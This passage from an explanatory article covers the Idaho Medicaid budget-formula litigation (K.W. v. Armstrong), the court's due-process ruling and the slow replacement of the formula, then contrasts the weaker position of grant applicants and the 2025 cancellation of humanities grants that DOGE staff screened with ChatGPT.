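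The department had once let people ask for a human to reconsider their budgets, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. This was a strong warning about the formula, although people with low budgets were probably more likely to ask, so the figure can't be applied to all budgets. The department later abolished these reconsiderations. It also knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but didn't, and it never checked how many people had received too little. One of its managers said lawyers had advised against testing or improving the formula during the lawsuit.

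### Why the appeals failed too

People could still appeal, but they had little chance of correcting an error. A manager could raise a budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety", a phrase that no law or regulation defined. If the manager refused, the department did not say why. At a later hearing, people could not use the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities and behaviour, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher held the copyright and wanted to keep the booklet confidential.

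Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A department manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything," when asked how someone without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer would manage to appeal.

The court decided what the Constitution required by weighing how much people stood to lose, how likely the process was to make mistakes, and what better safeguards would cost the state. It ruled in March 2016 that the unreliable formula deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily and so violated their right to due process. The state had to prepare a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. It also had to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons when it refused a review, let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, and make sure each person had a suitable representative. The court did not ban formulas and said it was not requiring perfection.

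The plaintiffs had already won a federal appeals court ruling in 2015 that Idaho must tell people why it intends to change their benefits, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains. Idaho had at first called its formula a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs.

Fixing the formula has taken much longer than defeating it. The two sides settled later in 2016, and Courthouse News Service reported that a new tool might take two years, during which people would keep their existing budgets. In 2023, the state was still trying to keep its decision procedures secret, but a judge refused to allow it (ACLU of Idaho, *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program*, 2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. By November 2025, more than nine years after the settlement, the new system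 was still not in place.

Grant applicants would find it hard to win a similar case. The Idaho plaintiffs were already entitled to benefits, which American law treats as a kind of property, whereas an applicant usually has no right to a grant. Constitutional due process also restrains governments, not private foundations or groups of software donors. Most applicants can therefore appeal only if the funder chooses to allow it.

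People who already hold government grants are in a stronger position, as a dispute over American humanities funding illustrates. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had asked ChatGPT whether projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Nobody had trained ChatGPT on expert judgments about these grants, and the endowment's review process had approved them.

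In an early ruling on free speech grounds in July 2025, a federal judge in New York found that authors who had lost grants were likely to show that the government had discriminated against their viewpoints. A more accurate classifier would not have helped the government, because the objection was to cancelling grants for the views they expressed. In the Idaho case, by contrast, much of the court's criticism would have been answered by a more accurate formula.
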